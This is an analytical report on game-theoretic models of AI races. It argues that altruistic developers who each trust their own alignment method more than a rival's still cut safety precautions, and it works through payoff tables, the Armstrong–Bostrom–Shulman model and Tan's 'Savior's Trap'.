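# Altruistic AI races: how developers who care about safety compete when each trusts its own alignment method

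## Safety-minded developers, their methods and the race

An altruistic AI race is a competition to build very powerful AI among developers who all want it to be safe, but who each believe their own way of making it safe is the most likely to work. Most writing on AI races assumes a selfish stake, such as money, market share or military advantage. It is less clear why developers without such a stake would hurry. If they all want a safe outcome for the world and none minds who brings it about, the one in front could slow down to take precautions and the one behind could wait, without either losing anything.

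A developer that doesn't care who gets the credit may still care a great deal whose system arrives first, because it thinks a rival's system is more likely to go wrong than its own. A precise definition of a race helps show when that worry is strong enough to produce one.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. In the worrying kind of AI race, developers also gain speed by taking less care, where care means the share of full precautions that a developer takes. Testing a system, studying its likely effects and delaying a release that fails a safety check all take money and time that could have gone into finishing sooner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise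 assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is faster and easier to build without regard for safety than to build safely. AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

Being first may matter less than people in the industry suppose. Askell and colleagues, who present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can copy the leader's research and enter a market that others have already explored. A race can also continue indefinitely, with no finishing line, as firms compete to stay ahead. They have the strongest reason to hurry when the gap between them is small.

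Developers can also move fast without being in a race. AI Impacts, a research group, compares the situation to a supposed chess tournament in which all the prizes go to the winners at checkers. The players may try hard to win at chess, but the incentives are not those of a chess tournament. Similarly, many firms may be building AI very fast even though speed is not the best move for any of them. A developer might also want to go fast for reasons unrelated to rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against racing but discusses one such reason, which is that if safety research advances mainly through work on the most capable systems, slowing their development also slows safety research.

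Developers differ in what they want from winning. An altruistic developer values a safe outcome whoever brings it about, while a profit-driven developer values only its own safe success. If safe, powerful AI scores 1 and a catastrophe scores 0, the altruistic developer scores 1 when anyone succeeds safely. The profit-driven developer scores 1 only when it succeeds safely itself, and 0 when a rival does.

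Even a firm that cares only about profit has a reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would harm its customers and staff and destroy the prize it was racing for. But it gains nothing from a rival's safe success. Its caution may also fall short because, as Askell and colleagues note, a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, so it may give the very worst outcomes too little weight. They treat the purely profit-seeking firm as a worst case and do not find it a plausible description of real companies, whose staff and investors care about how their products affect people. The purely altruistic developer is also an idealisation, used to show how much racing remains when developers are not motivated by greed.

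### How the methods differ

An alignment method is a developer's way of making an AI system reliably do what it should. The leading companies describe their methods publicly, with different emphases.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long written document. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts two ways of guiding a model: giving it clear rules and cultivating good judgment. Anthropic now prefers to explain its reasons rather than only list rules, hoping that a model that understands the reasons will handle unforeseen situations better. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the document's principles during training to critique and revise its own answers.

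OpenAI has trained its o-series reasoning models on the text of a safety specification so that they reason through the relevant rules before answering. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the company described the underlying alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026, as the "main lever" for avoiding harm. Monitoring the model's written reasoning is an extra layer of protection.

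Google DeepMind emphasizes oversight more. In describing its published safety approach, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum highlight the hope that future AI will improve human supervision of AI systems, or even make it unnecessary through automated methods.

These approaches overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI both start from a written text, and OpenAI combines training with monitoring. But developers can disagree about which part safety will depend on most when systems become far more capable, and this disagreement is not new. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) assessed each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is one that people would want a system to pursue, and inner alignment is whether training produces a system that pursues it. The other two criteria, both about competitiveness, are whether the training process can keep up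 with other ways of building advanced AI and whether the finished system can do the work people want from it. A developer can therefore reject a rival's method on several grounds without doubting the rival's good intentions. It may think, for instance, that the rival has chosen the wrong objective, or that the objective is fine but the training will not instil it.

### When holding back is stable

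Whether this kind of disagreement leads developers to rush depends on what each expects the other to do. The standard tool in game theory for analyzing such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Players can get stuck in an equilibrium that is good for none of them.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive A, while the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added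 danger of catastrophe.

The same arithmetic applies to two companies. Suppose A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1, which are illustrative values and not from the RAND report. When both hold back, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A developer that accelerates alone wins three times in four, so it expects 8 minus the cost of 1, which is 7. The first number in each cell below is Developer 1's expected payoff.

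| Danger from haste is small (c = 1) | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Developer 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

When both developers hold back (top left cell), each scores 6, but either could score 7 by accelerating alone. When both accelerate (bottom right cell), each scores 5, and a developer that slows down alone drops to 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerating is the only equilibrium, although both would score higher if they both held back.

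Now raise the danger from haste to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| Danger from haste is large (c = 4) | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1 accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer that hurries while the other holds back now gets 4 instead of the 6 in the top left cell, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. Mutual haste is still an equilibrium too, because a developer that slows down alone falls from 2 to 0. This is an assurance game, in which each side is content to hold back if it is sure the other will. Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and other writers call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

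The outcome in the RAND model depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds the danger, c. In both tables that gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is more than the danger of 1 in one table and less than the danger of 4 in the other.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result in a different way. Its players choose whether to build superintelligence. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 balances a 10% chance of losing 9. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

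In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back does little unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking it. In an assurance game, the promise serves both sides, but each may find it hard to believe the other. This matters because in every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a player that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

### Three reasons for wanting to win

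Both models assume that each side would rather win than lose. A side might prefer winning for at least three reasons, which are often conflated in discussions of AI races.

One motive for racing is private gain. The winner gets the revenue, the prestige or the power, and the loser would accept the outcome if given a large enough share of the proceeds.

Another is a difference in values. A developer may expect its rival's AI to work exactly as the rival intends and still object to what the rival intends. Rendall and colleagues criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for an American lead. One of his fears was that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. A share of the profits would not reduce that fear, but a say in how the AI is used might. The best-known formal model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, can represent both private gain and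 differing values with a single number, enmity, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's safe win than its own.

Different beliefs about what is safe drive an altruistic race. The developer would gladly see a rival succeed safely but doesn't expect it to. Only evidence that the rival's method works would reassure the developer, not money or a vote on how the AI is used. Rendall and colleagues touch on this case when they observe that even actors who try to behave responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may end up deciding for everyone. Askell and colleagues mention an extreme version in a footnote, in which a company might release a system it considers worse than no system if it thinks the rival's would be worse still.

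Relative trust, written q, measures the extent of such a disagreement. It is the chance of success that a developer gives a rival's method, divided by the chance it gives its own, with both developers taking equal care. Suppose two neighbours want to get a sick child to hospital after a storm, and each knows a different road. Each gives their own road an 80% chance of being clear and the other's 40%, so each has a relative trust of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Neither minds who drives, but both will rush to their cars because if one stops to check the fuel, the other may leave first with the child.

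A q of 1 means that a developer trusts its rival's method as much as its own, and a q of 0 means that it doesn't trust the rival's method at all. Because q is a ratio, it doesn't measure how hopeful the developer is overall, so chances of 8% and 4% also give 0.5. Two developers can both have a q below 1, as the neighbours do, although at most one of them can be right about which method is better. Askell and colleagues use "trust" differently, to mean confidence that the other side will cooperate. A developer could be certain that its rival will keep every promise and still think that the rival's method will fail.

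The two tables can also describe developers who seek no private gain. Suppose each developer cares only about the outcome for the world, and scores it 10 if its own method shapes the first AGI and 2 if the rival's does, because it thinks the rival's method is one fifth as likely to work. Relative trust, q, is then 0.2, and every number in the tables stays the same. This is an adaptation of Abraham and colleagues' formula, not their result, because they assume that both sides see the benefits and risks alike and leave differing perceptions to later work. The expected gain from accelerating alone is now 2.5 × (1 − q), which is zero at full trust, so nobody has a reason to hurry. With the danger from haste at 1, two altruistic developers face a prisoner's dilemma as soon as each one's relative trust drops below 0.6. With the danger at 4 they never do, even when q is zero, but they can still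 end up racing if each expects the other to.

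## Why developers who share a goal still cut corners

The two tables gave each developer only two options, holding back or accelerating. In practice, a developer chooses how much care to take, and that choice affects both how soon it finishes and how likely its system is to be safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this choice that several later papers extend.

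Each team in the model has a capability c, which it can't change during the race, and chooses a level of care s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so taking more care lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI is safe. The enmity e is 0 when a team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, and 1 when a rival's safe AI is no better for it than a disaster.

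Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.7. If both take full care, the stronger team wins and its AI is certain to be safe. But the weaker team could cut its care to just under 0.8 and narrowly take the lead. With an enmity of 1, it gets nothing by losing and almost 0.8 by winning, so it cuts. The stronger team then cuts its care to stay ahead, the weaker team cuts again, and the cycle continues.

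The teams stop cutting corners when the trailing team no longer gains by overtaking. If the leader is ahead in capability by Δ, here 0.2, and takes care s, the trailing team must drop its care to just below s − Δ to overtake, and its payoff is also just below s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s, so overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is larger than Δ/e. The leader can therefore take care up to Δ/e, or full care if Δ/e is 1 or more, and still win. In the example Δ/e is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader would much rather have taken full care, and the trailing team gained nothing by forcing it to take less.

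### Enmity, numbers and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and skimping on precautions gains little. Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

The case where nobody knows anything is the easiest to solve. All n teams choose the same level of care, s, so each wins with chance 1/n. If one team trims its care by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, equal to the same amount times 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(ne).

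The table gives the rule for care in each case and the probability of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's care (never above 1) | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (ne) | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | c / (1 + (n − 1)e) | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
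| Everybody's | Δ / e | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The table shows how risk changes with enmity and the number of teams. Its percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real developers. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. Extra teams raise it throughout this table, though they can lower it in the middle row when skill matters more. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only low-capability teams take risks and the winner out of five is rarely one of them. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model and finds that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts it toward speed.

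Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity and on µ. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ at 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that can see a rival close behind has to take less care, however capable it is. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in *AI and Society* in 2016, they said the practical lesson depended on the results holding up in more realistic models.

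### Distrust does the work of enmity

None of this seems to apply to altruistic developers. They don't mind who succeeds, so their enmity should be 0, and the formula for known capabilities then gives full care.

An altruistic developer still has to estimate how likely its rival is to succeed. With relative trust q, it thinks a rival taking care s will succeed with probability q × s, so it values the rival's win at q × s. A team with enmity e values a rival's win at (1 − e) × s. These values are equal when e = 1 − q, so an altruist that trusts its rival's method half as much as its own makes the same choices as a team with an enmity of 0.5. This equivalence is original to this report. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a matter of what teams want.

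With capabilities known, the leader's care becomes the smaller of 1 and Δ/(1 − q), where Δ is its lead and q is the trailing developer's relative trust in the leader's method. If the lead is again 0.2 and q is 0.8, the leader can take full care. If q is 0.5, it can take only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance that its haste causes a disaster. If q is 0, it can take only 0.2, the same as against a firm that places no value on anyone else's success.

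The leader's opinion of the trailing developer's method doesn't appear in the formula. A leader might admire its rival's work and still have to rush, because the rival's doubts about the leader's method make overtaking attractive. The leader could gain time by convincing that rival that the leader's method works, even if it convinced nobody else.

For a given q, a developer's general optimism doesn't affect how hard it races either. If it cuts its estimates for both methods to a tenth, its payoffs from overtaking and from staying behind also shrink to a tenth, so the comparison between them stays the same. This depends on the model's assumption that somebody will build the AI whatever happens. If "nobody builds it" were a possible outcome, a pessimist might well prefer it.

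The nearest published precedent is a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*. It uses α for how much a player values a rival's safe AI compared with its own, and β for how safe the rival's AI is likely to be compared with its own. α and β affect whether the player should move resources from safety to speed only through their product. The post has β reflect how much the rival spends on safety, but the algebra is the same if β reflects doubts about the rival's method. A developer can also have both enmity toward a rival and doubts about its method. If its enmity is 0.2 and its relative trust is 0.5, it values a rival's win at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 of its own, so it behaves like a developer with an enmity of 0.6 and no such doubts.

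### What happens at a tie

If the two developers are exactly level, Δ is 0 and so is Δ/(1 − q) for any q below 1. So in the model, two altruists who trust each other's methods 99% as much as their own would take no care. This result is hard to believe, and it comes from the model's rule for deciding the winner.

If both developers choose a care of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. By its own estimate, each expects about 0.4975, slightly less than 0.5 because of the 1% of missing trust. If one of them cuts its care to 0.499, it wins for certain and expects 0.499. A small enough cut is worth making at every level of care down to zero, because it turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. The LessWrong post explains the problem in general terms: a finite gain outweighs an infinitesimal loss, and the finite gain comes from the discontinuity at the tie. In reality, though, a developer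 that is slightly faster is only slightly more likely to finish first.

A smoother race removes the discontinuity. This model is also an original derivation. Developer 1 chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, and Developer 2 chooses a speed y. Developer 1 finishes first with chance x/(x + y), and if it does, its system is safe with chance 1 − x. Both are altruists with relative trust q. Developer 1's expected payoff is the chance that it wins safely plus q times the chance that Developer 2 does:

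U = [x(1 − x) + q·y(1 − y)] / (x + y)

Developer 1 has found its best speed when a small change in x no longer changes U. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives

(1 − 2x)(x + y) = x(1 − x) + q·y(1 − y)

The developers are alike, so in a symmetric equilibrium y equals x. The equation becomes 2x(1 − 2x) = (1 + q)·x(1 − x). Dividing both sides by x leaves 2 − 4x = (1 + q)(1 − x), and solving for x gives

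x = (1 − q) / (3 − q)

Each developer's system is safe with probability 1 − x, so x is also the risk that haste adds. This risk excludes the chance that a method would have failed even with full care. For n developers, the same steps give x = (n − 1)(1 − q) / [2n − 1 − (n − 1)q].

| Relative trust (q) | Risk from haste, 2 developers | Risk from haste, 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 14% |
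| 0.5 | 20% | 29% |
| 0 | 33% | 44% |

(At full trust the speeds shrink toward zero, where x/(x + y) has no value, so the first row is a limit.)

In the smooth race, distrust is still enough to make altruists hurry, but slight distrust does little damage. The total collapse of care at a tie was an artefact of the earlier model. At a relative trust of 0.5, two evenly matched developers run a 20% risk from haste instead of 100%.

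Both developers would prefer a slower race. At a trust of 0.5, each runs at a speed of 0.2 and expects a value of 0.6 by its own estimate, but would expect close to 0.75 if both slowed almost to a stop. If they agreed to a speed of 0.1, each would expect 0.675. But if one kept the agreement, the other would do best at a speed of about 0.155, where it would expect 0.69. Each therefore has an incentive to go slightly faster than agreed, and as they respond to each other, both return to a speed of 0.2.

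### How surely a small lead wins

The two models differ in how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls this the decisiveness of a race, m. The paper models two states competing over a dangerous military technology. It keeps the older model's capabilities, care and enmity, but the state with the higher score is more likely to win, not certain to. If its score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)). A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the leader's care approaches Δ/e, so the model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limiting case of this one.

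More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness, m, when states know neither side's capability or only their own, except where the risk is zero. When states know both capabilities, they prove only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply, then dips slightly once m passes about 20.

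Their formula also allows a second check on what happens at a tie (again an original calculation). For two evenly matched altruists who know each other's capabilities, the equilibrium level of care is 2/(m(1 − q)), capped at full care, which is 1. At a relative trust of 0.5, they take full care as long as m is 4 or less, two thirds of full care when m is 6, and a fifth when m is 20. So it takes both distrust and a decisive race (a high m) to make them careless. In the smooth race, by contrast, any distrust caused some haste, because speed counted proportionally and a developer going at a speed of 0.01 could nearly double its odds by going at 0.02.

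Adding luck also removes an odd result from the older model. Suppose two altruists each know only their own capability and µ is 0.5. If we put 1 − q in place of e in the formula, the risk of disaster approaches 67% as their relative trust approaches 1, though one would expect it to vanish. This happens because a developer with very low capability hardly ever wins, so it has little to lose by taking less care. A developer just above it then has to take less care too in order to stay ahead, whatever it thinks of the rival's method, and the same pressure reaches more capable developers in turn. When luck plays some part in who wins, as in the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, care does rise to full as enmity disappears.

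Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see roughly how long the work would take. Funding rose sharply, secrecy tightened, and the United States went on to the Trinity test even though Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in those years, which would have hurried the project anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues also admit that decisiveness is hard to measure.

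### When knowing the rival's capabilities helps

Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. If they learn that one is far ahead, the weaker side has little reason to gamble and the stronger side can be careful. If they learn that they are nearly even, both cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, this knowledge makes the race safer when luck matters a lot and more dangerous when it matters little.

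In their worked case, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, when m is below 6 the race is safer if both sides know both capabilities, and when m is above 6 it is safer if each knows only its own. Even above 6, openness doesn't necessarily add much risk. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49% whether each side knows both capabilities or only its own. For altruistic developers, an enmity of 0.9 corresponds to a relative trust of only 0.1, which is severe distrust.

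Two Cold War examples suggest that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. In the satellite race, it had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite within four months.

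A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that in AI nobody knows who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture much of the value, so extra information would not reveal a sharp drop in payoff between first and second place. That may hold for ordinary products, but it is less convincing for altruists who expect the first very powerful system to settle the outcome, because they fear a rival getting there first rather than the loss of a market.

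### Where distrust and enmity part ways

Distrust and enmity produce the same behaviour within a single race, but they have different remedies. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can arise because the sides are already rivals or because losing could leave one of them much weaker. They presume that the United States would have accepted less risk if it had been racing Britain rather than Germany to build the bomb. But an American physicist who thought British colleagues had miscalculated whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere would still have wanted to finish first, however friendly the two countries were.

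Sharing profits is one way to reduce enmity, but it changes nothing between altruists who distrust each other's methods. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the firms start with an enmity of 1, promise half, and value the causes that receive the money as highly as their own profits. Losing is then worth half as much to a firm as winning, so enmity falls to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's care doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

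If the trailing developer instead sees test results that persuade it the leader's method is nearly as good as its own, q rises and the leader can slow down. If the results show that the leader's method is better, q rises above 1 and the trailing developer wants the leader to win. The race comes from disagreement about which method is better, so even a large difference in quality doesn't cause a race if both developers agree. How long the disagreement lasts depends on why each developer trusts its own method.

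Developers can raise trust by publishing evidence that their alignment method works. This doesn't reveal how close the race is, as long as they can separate that evidence from information about capabilities. Publishing how capable a system is may reveal a close race and make it worse, as the information results suggest.

Developers can also share their alignment methods. Armstrong and colleagues include sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity, along with merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Sharing works more directly for altruists, because if the leader adopts the trailing developer's method, the trailing developer no longer has a reason to overtake. But the leader believes that method is worse than its own. Sharing is easiest when the methods can be combined, so that neither side has to give up its own.

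A developer may also be right to distrust its rival's method, in which case the race does harm by sometimes letting the worse method win, as well as by causing haste. Suppose each of two developers gives its own method an 80% chance of working with full care and the other's 40%, and the first developer is right about both. If it built the system alone with full care, the chance of success would be 80%. If a coin toss decided who built it, still with full care, the chance would be 60%. In the smooth race, each developer wins half the time and haste cuts that 60% by a fifth, to 48%. Haste therefore lowers the chance of success by 12 percentage points, while letting the race pick the method lowers it by 20 points that no amount of added care would recover.

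In the models described so far, the rival's system does no harm if it comes second. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension where the loser's care also affects the risk of disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's care counts, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care. Enmity still gives their states a reason to hurry, because each would rather win. But if both systems will be used regardless, and either could cause a disaster, a developer that merely distrusts its rival's method gains nothing by being first unless the first system can prevent or contain the failure of the second. An altruistic developer that hurries because of its rival's method is assuming that its own system could do this.

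### What a single round leaves out

In all of these models, developers choose once, at the same time. Real developers release one system after another, watch what their rivals do, and learn from accidents and from each other's research. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote before solving for the equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues list their model's omissions more fully: decisiveness never changes, states can't make agreements, and nobody can stay out of the race.

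Developers can have reason to hold back if their rivals will respond to cheating. Under the agreement to go at a speed of 0.1, each developer wanted to cheat because that raised its payoff from 0.675 to 0.69. If they run the same race repeatedly, and a single breach returns them to a speed of 0.2 for good, a developer that cheats gains 0.015 now and loses 0.075 in every later round. It will keep the agreement if it gives the next round at least about a sixth as much weight as the present one. But a developer that believes the coming system will decide everything expects no later rounds, so for it the race is one-shot, whatever the history of the industry.

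Repeated competition can also increase the pressure to cut corners. Another comment under the LessWrong post argues that the strongest pressure comes from hundreds of small rounds, each of which earns the more capable developer money and power for the next. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race this way. In each round, the teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions avoids their cost and moves faster, but if it is caught, its products earn nothing that round. This pressure can exist even when no team distrusts another's method, and a purely altruistic developer may still need the earnings to keep up.

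A lead may also produce less care than the formula Δ/(1 − q) suggests. In the one-shot model, a developer far behind gives up and lets the leader take its time. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the human participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't AI developers and had no alignment methods to believe in, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of position but not of trust. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, makes the laggard's behaviour depend on hostility, and a moderately adversarial laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the finding on gaps, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is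 high. If distrust acts like enmity in that setting too, a long lead would calm a rival that half trusts the leader but might provoke one that doesn't trust it at all.

In the one-shot models, it helps if developers don't know how close their rivals are, because a developer that can't see a close rival doesn't react to one. This is the models' least secure advice once developers can respond to each other, because a developer that can't see its rival also can't tell whether the rival has slowed down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a slower pace.

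## The argument that someone worse will build it first

A developer that wants to justify moving fast can say that if it holds back, someone less careful will get there first. The heads of several AI companies have said something like this, and a developer that wants only a safe outcome can say it sincerely. The argument rests on four claims:

1. If the developer waits, a rival will deploy its own system.
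2. The rival's method is less likely to produce a safe system.
3. By deploying first, the developer prevents the rival's deployment or makes the rival's system harmless.
4. Hurrying doesn't add more danger than it removes.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. A developer with an unusually safe method has no reason to rush if no rival is about to deploy. And if its system couldn't stop the rival's, deploying early would only add a second dangerous system.

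### Why a shared catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible risk won't stop a race if the catastrophe would hit every competitor equally.

Tan's model has two players, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI. The system is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The player that deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, so the payoffs are:

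Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a player that holds back suffers just as much if its rival's system fails. This term therefore cancels, and going first is better than coming second by πV − I, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 0.9, I is 9 and D is 900 (illustrative numbers, not Tan's). Going first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 10. But it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 110, because the expected loss from catastrophe is 90. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 50, for example, going first is worth −54 and coming second is worth −90, so each player wants to go first, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed.

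If D rises to 9,000, the bottom of the region stays at 10 and the top rises to 1,010. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not deter any player from deploying, and it widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't strike first survives as long as its rival also refrains, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. The AGI race lacks that safe alternative because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't.

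Concern for others doesn't restore the deterrent either. In Tan's calculation, a planner acting for both players counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player, and with the first set of numbers would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 210. But a single player that counted the catastrophe twice would still have the same 2D on both sides of its comparison, so the term would cancel out.

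### The Savior's Trap

So far both players have the same chance of building a safe system. Tan then lets each believe that its own precautions are better than its rival's. This gives each a motive to deploy early so that its rival doesn't deploy first. Tan calls this motive "benevolent preemption" and the situation the "Savior's Trap".

Let π be the chance of success that a developer gives its own system and π′ the chance it gives its rival's. Going first is now better than coming second by

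πV − I + D(π − π′)

The last term is the "saviour premium", the value of replacing a riskier deployment with a safer one. If π is 0.9, π′ is 0.8 and D is 900, the premium is 90. That is ten times the cost of deploying, so this developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Sharing the prize, one of Tan's proposed remedies, wouldn't reduce the premium, because it doesn't depend on V.

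The catastrophe term no longer cancels out, and it now favors speed because a larger D means a larger premium. Tan concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe and about their rivals' safety have the strongest incentive to race, and links this to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group acts for everyone.

### When fear speeds a developer up

That conclusion depends on the rival being certain to deploy. The formula below drops this assumption. It is an original extension of Tan's model and omits the cost I to keep the arithmetic short.

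If the developer deploys now, it expects πV − (1 − π)D. If it waits, its rival deploys with probability r, and the rival's system then fails with probability 1 − π′, so the developer expects −r(1 − π′)D. If the rival holds back too, nothing happens and the developer scores 0. The gain from deploying now is the difference:

πV + D[r(1 − π′) − (1 − π)]

The bracket is the chance of catastrophe if the developer waits minus the chance if it deploys. A greater fear of catastrophe speeds the developer up when the bracket is positive and slows the developer down when the bracket is negative. If r is 1, the formula is the same as Tan's with no deployment cost. If r is 0, it matches Tan's formula for the nuclear standoff, where a larger D always favours restraint.

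With π at 0.9 and π′ at 0.8, the bracket is 0.2r − 0.1, which is zero when r is 0.5. The table shows the gain from deploying now when the prize is 10.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the developer waits (r) | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 3 | −51 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 15 | 69 |
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 109 |

Two developers could agree on every technical question and on how bad a catastrophe would be, but reach opposite conclusions because one puts r at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. Their disagreement grows the worse they think a catastrophe would be.

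Fear switches from slowing a developer down to speeding it up when r exceeds (1 − π)/(1 − π′), the developer's own chance of failure divided by its rival's. General optimism therefore matters, unlike in the earlier models, where somebody always built the AI. If a developer gives its own method an 80% chance of success and its rival's 40%, its relative trust is 0.5, and fear speeds it up once r exceeds one third. A developer that gives them 8% and 4% has the same relative trust, but r must exceed about 0.96. When both systems will almost certainly fail, it matters little which one is deployed first, and even a small chance that nobody deploys is worth preserving.

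This formula applies to a developer that wants the prize as well as a safe outcome, because it gets V only if it succeeds itself. An altruist also gets V when its rival succeeds, which reduces its gain from deploying by rπ′V. If the rival is certain to deploy, the altruist's gain is (π − π′)(V + D), which is positive whenever it trusts its own method more than its rival's. If the catastrophe is much larger than the prize, the altruist's threshold for r is almost the same as before.

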